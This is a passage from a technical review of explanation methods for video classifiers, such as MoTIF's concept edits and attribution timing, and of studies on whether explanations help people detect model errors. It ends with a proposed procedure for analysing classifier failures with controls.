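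Four clips are too few to settle this. Knab and colleagues call them representative but don't report how many other errors show the same patterns. Even if they had drawn four failures at random and found that one reason fitted all of them, the share of all failures it fits could be as low as 47% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Here, three of the four reasons involve attention that is too flat or too diffuse, and nobody has counted how often such attention comes with a correct answer.

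### What MoTIF's interventions add

Knab and colleagues report no edits to these four clips, but they did edit MoTIF's concepts in larger sets of videos. Setting every concept to zero in the most influential window left 86.6% of predictions on Breakfast unchanged, compared with 98.6% for a random window. On HMDB51, the figures were 87.5% and 96.3%. Most predictions therefore did not depend on any single window, which is a reason to doubt that one moment caused an error unless this has been tested. There are no separate figures for misclassified clips.

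They also tried to repair errors. From each of the two datasets, they took 30 misclassified clips whose true class was among the five highest-scoring classes, then changed a few concepts by hand. A global edit changes a concept in every window, while a local edit changes it in one.

| Edits allowed | Breakfast, global | Breakfast, local | HMDB51, global | HMDB51, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | 47% | 10% |
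| 2 | 47% | 10% | 60% | 23% |
| 3 | 57% | 17% | 70% | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 83% | 30% |

So with four global edits, someone who knows the right answer can usually get MoTIF to give it. The selection makes this easier, since a true class among the top five has often lost by only a small margin. (Breakfast has just ten classes, so the rule is less strict there.)

A successful repair doesn't show what caused the error. In the basketball example, raising "jump" from 2.2 to 2.5 in the second window is enough to change the prediction to "basketball dunk", even if 2.2 was an accurate score for the leap. Raising any concept that favours the true class can correct a close misclassification. A useful control would give the same person the same number of edits to change each prediction to another wrong class from the top five. If that worked just as often, the 80% would mainly measure how easy the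 model is to steer.

Two individual examples are more informative because the edits are small and specific. MoTIF classified a clip of someone applying lipstick as "shaving beard", and setting the concept "barber chair" to zero corrected it. In an SSv2 clip, MoTIF predicted "pretending to scoop something up" when the person really did scoop it up. Setting "pouring" to zero in the first window alone corrected the prediction, so this edit points to a moment as well as a concept.

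Knab and colleagues say that "barber chair" was active because the person was seated. The edit shows that the prediction depended on this concept channel, but not what activated the channel. It could also have been a mirror or a close view of a face. Blurring the chair in the video and measuring the concept score again would test their explanation. A second useful test would be to remove "barber chair" from clips that do show shaving. If MoTIF then misclassified many of them, the concept would be a useful cue that misled in one clip, and deleting it would do more harm than good.

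### Explanations that people prefer

Knab and colleagues also asked eight raters, none of them authors, which of two kinds of explanation they preferred. One listed eight concepts for the whole video. The other listed four of those and four concepts tied to a particular window. Three raters judged each of the 24 trials. They preferred the list with local concepts in 55.6% of the 72 ratings and the global list in 23.6%, and the rest were ties.

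This is evidence that people find timing useful, or at least like having it. It is weak evidence about faithfulness, because both lists come from the same contributions in the same model. A rater could prefer the more detailed list without knowing whether the cited window affected the prediction.

In a second study, a language model compared explanations from standard MoTIF with those from the version with full attention. In 400 blinded trials, all on clips where both versions predicted the same class, it chose the standard explanation 67.3% of the time and the full-attention explanation 17.3%.

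The judge could assess whether the concepts made sense for the predicted class, but not whether the network had used them. This favours circular lists, such as explaining the answer "eat" by the concept "eat". Including only matching predictions also leaves out every clip that only one version classified correctly, and those clips would be the most useful for studying errors.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

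It would be more useful to know whether an explanation helps people catch a wrong answer. Most of the recent experiments on this concern written explanations or decisions unrelated to video, so they are only indirect evidence about attribution maps, but their results are fairly consistent.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI system with and without an explanation in words. People followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. If the system is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from about 64% to 67% with explanations, although people catch no more errors. Readers of a study that reported only overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that explanations help people spot mistakes.

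*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more persuasive the explanations were, the worse people were at detecting a language model's wrong answers. People gave the highest helpfulness ratings to explanations written after the answer, with no connection to how the model had reached it, and the lowest to the model's own reasoning traces.

The same study also shows that people can get a good detection score without insight into which answers are wrong. When people found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and because most of the answers in that group happened to be wrong, this general distrust improved their scores. A fair test therefore has to count how often people reject right answers as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

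Two other experiments found no gain in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without meaningfully improving their average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI with persuasive explanations than with the prediction alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when the AI was wrong, people were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw an explanation. The sample was small, so this result can't rule out a modest effect.

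There is at least one positive result. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) explained predictions by showing similar examples, and compared its way of choosing them with ordinary nearest neighbours. People rated how correct each prediction seemed. Misclassified cases averaged 2.49 with the new method and 2.83 with the ordinary one. Ratings for correct cases were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35, so the lower ratings for errors didn't come from general distrust. The comparison doesn't show how either method would compare with no explanation. For the apple clip, one could similarly show a few training clips of "eat" next to a few of "throw".

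It is hard to decide what to ask people when testing an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation may increase someone's trust in a model without improving their understanding of it. Some experiments therefore ask people to predict the model's output on new inputs. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a task closer to failure analysis, in which people choose which of six ranges of an input feature contains large model errors. The researchers determine the right choice from the model's behaviour. A similar test for a video classifier could ask people which of six kinds of clip the classifier tends to get wrong.

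Leading questions are another risk. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) showed people real driving videos and asked how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief about what the car was doing. It didn't ask about the correct belief because the explanation almost stated it. For the same reason, a study shouldn't show people a map with a bright spot on the bite and then ask whether the model relied on the bite.

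### Does an implausible map give an error away?

Maps might also be used to detect errors without a human reader, if wrong predictions tended to come with strange maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from one American hospital, then ran them on new images from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong.

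Their measure of plausibility is the share of the map that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image the chest takes up. They compared it with the margin between the network's score and its threshold. The table shows the results for the convolutional network. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

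| Test images | Plausibility of the map | Margin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Second American hospital | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Vietnamese hospitals | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The margin predicts errors only modestly well, but it did better than the map at every site. When Chapagai and colleagues added the maps' plausibility to an error detector based on the network's confidence, the detector improved by at most about 0.01, and for the convolutional network in Vietnam it got worse. After accounting for confidence, more plausible maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam. The maps had nonetheless passed the randomisation check.

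Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct flag. In their convolutional network, the values of the full class activation map add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the score lies but doesn't provide an independent check on the score.

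Much the same is true of MoTIF's concept contributions. When a wrong class scores highly, its list of concepts will probably look reasonable, as it does in the clips of basketball and eggs. Timing might still warn of an error in a way that a still image can't, for example if a peak falls before anyone touches the object. Whether it does is an open question, and the obvious baseline for comparison is the margin between the two highest class scores.

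### A procedure for analysing failures

The problems with the four published accounts suggest a better way to study errors:

1. **Sample the clips.** Draw failures at random from one kind of error, such as "throw" clips that the model calls "eat". Match each with a correct "eat" clip and a correct "throw" clip of similar length and, where possible, a similar score margin.
2. **Name the contrast class.** This is usually the true class. If the true class scored far below several others, compare the prediction with the runner-up as well.
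3. **Write down the claim before editing anything.** Include the result that would count against it. Vasu and colleagues did this for "wash" when they proposed that a static shortcut should survive freezing the clip to one frame.
4. **Make the edit, and make control edits.** Remove the same number of random windows or concepts, and apply the same edit to the matched successes.
5. **Count every clip.** Report how often the claim held, how often it failed and how often the controls gave the same result.

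The published accounts can all be turned into claims of this kind:

| Account | Result it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The bite drove "eat" | Replacing the bite lowers "eat" relative to "throw" | Replace as many other windows |
| "Scoreboard" can't separate the two classes | Zeroing it hardly changes the gap between their scores | Zero a concept whose class weights differ |
| Diffuse attention hid the complete tear | Concentrating attention on the last window corrects the answer | Concentrate it on another window |
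| Persistent attention to "grill" blurred the two egg dishes | Flat "grill" maps are more common in confused clips than in correct ones | Match the clips for length |

Comparing the failures with matched successes can change the conclusion. Suppose that removing the top window changes the prediction in 45 of 100 "throw" clips that the model calls "eat", while removing a random window changes it in only 5. The model clearly depends on the top window in many of these failures. But if removing the top window also changes 43 of 100 correct "eat" predictions, depending on one moment is how the model normally recognises eating. The cause of the errors must then lie elsewhere, perhaps in weak evidence for "throw".

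Clip counts also need care, because clips from the same video aren't independent. For their significance tests on EPIC-Kitchens, Vasu and colleagues averaged scores within each video before comparing methods, which reduced 9,385 clips to about 90 videos. Without that step, a quirk of one kitchen that supplied a hundred clips could look like a general cause of error.
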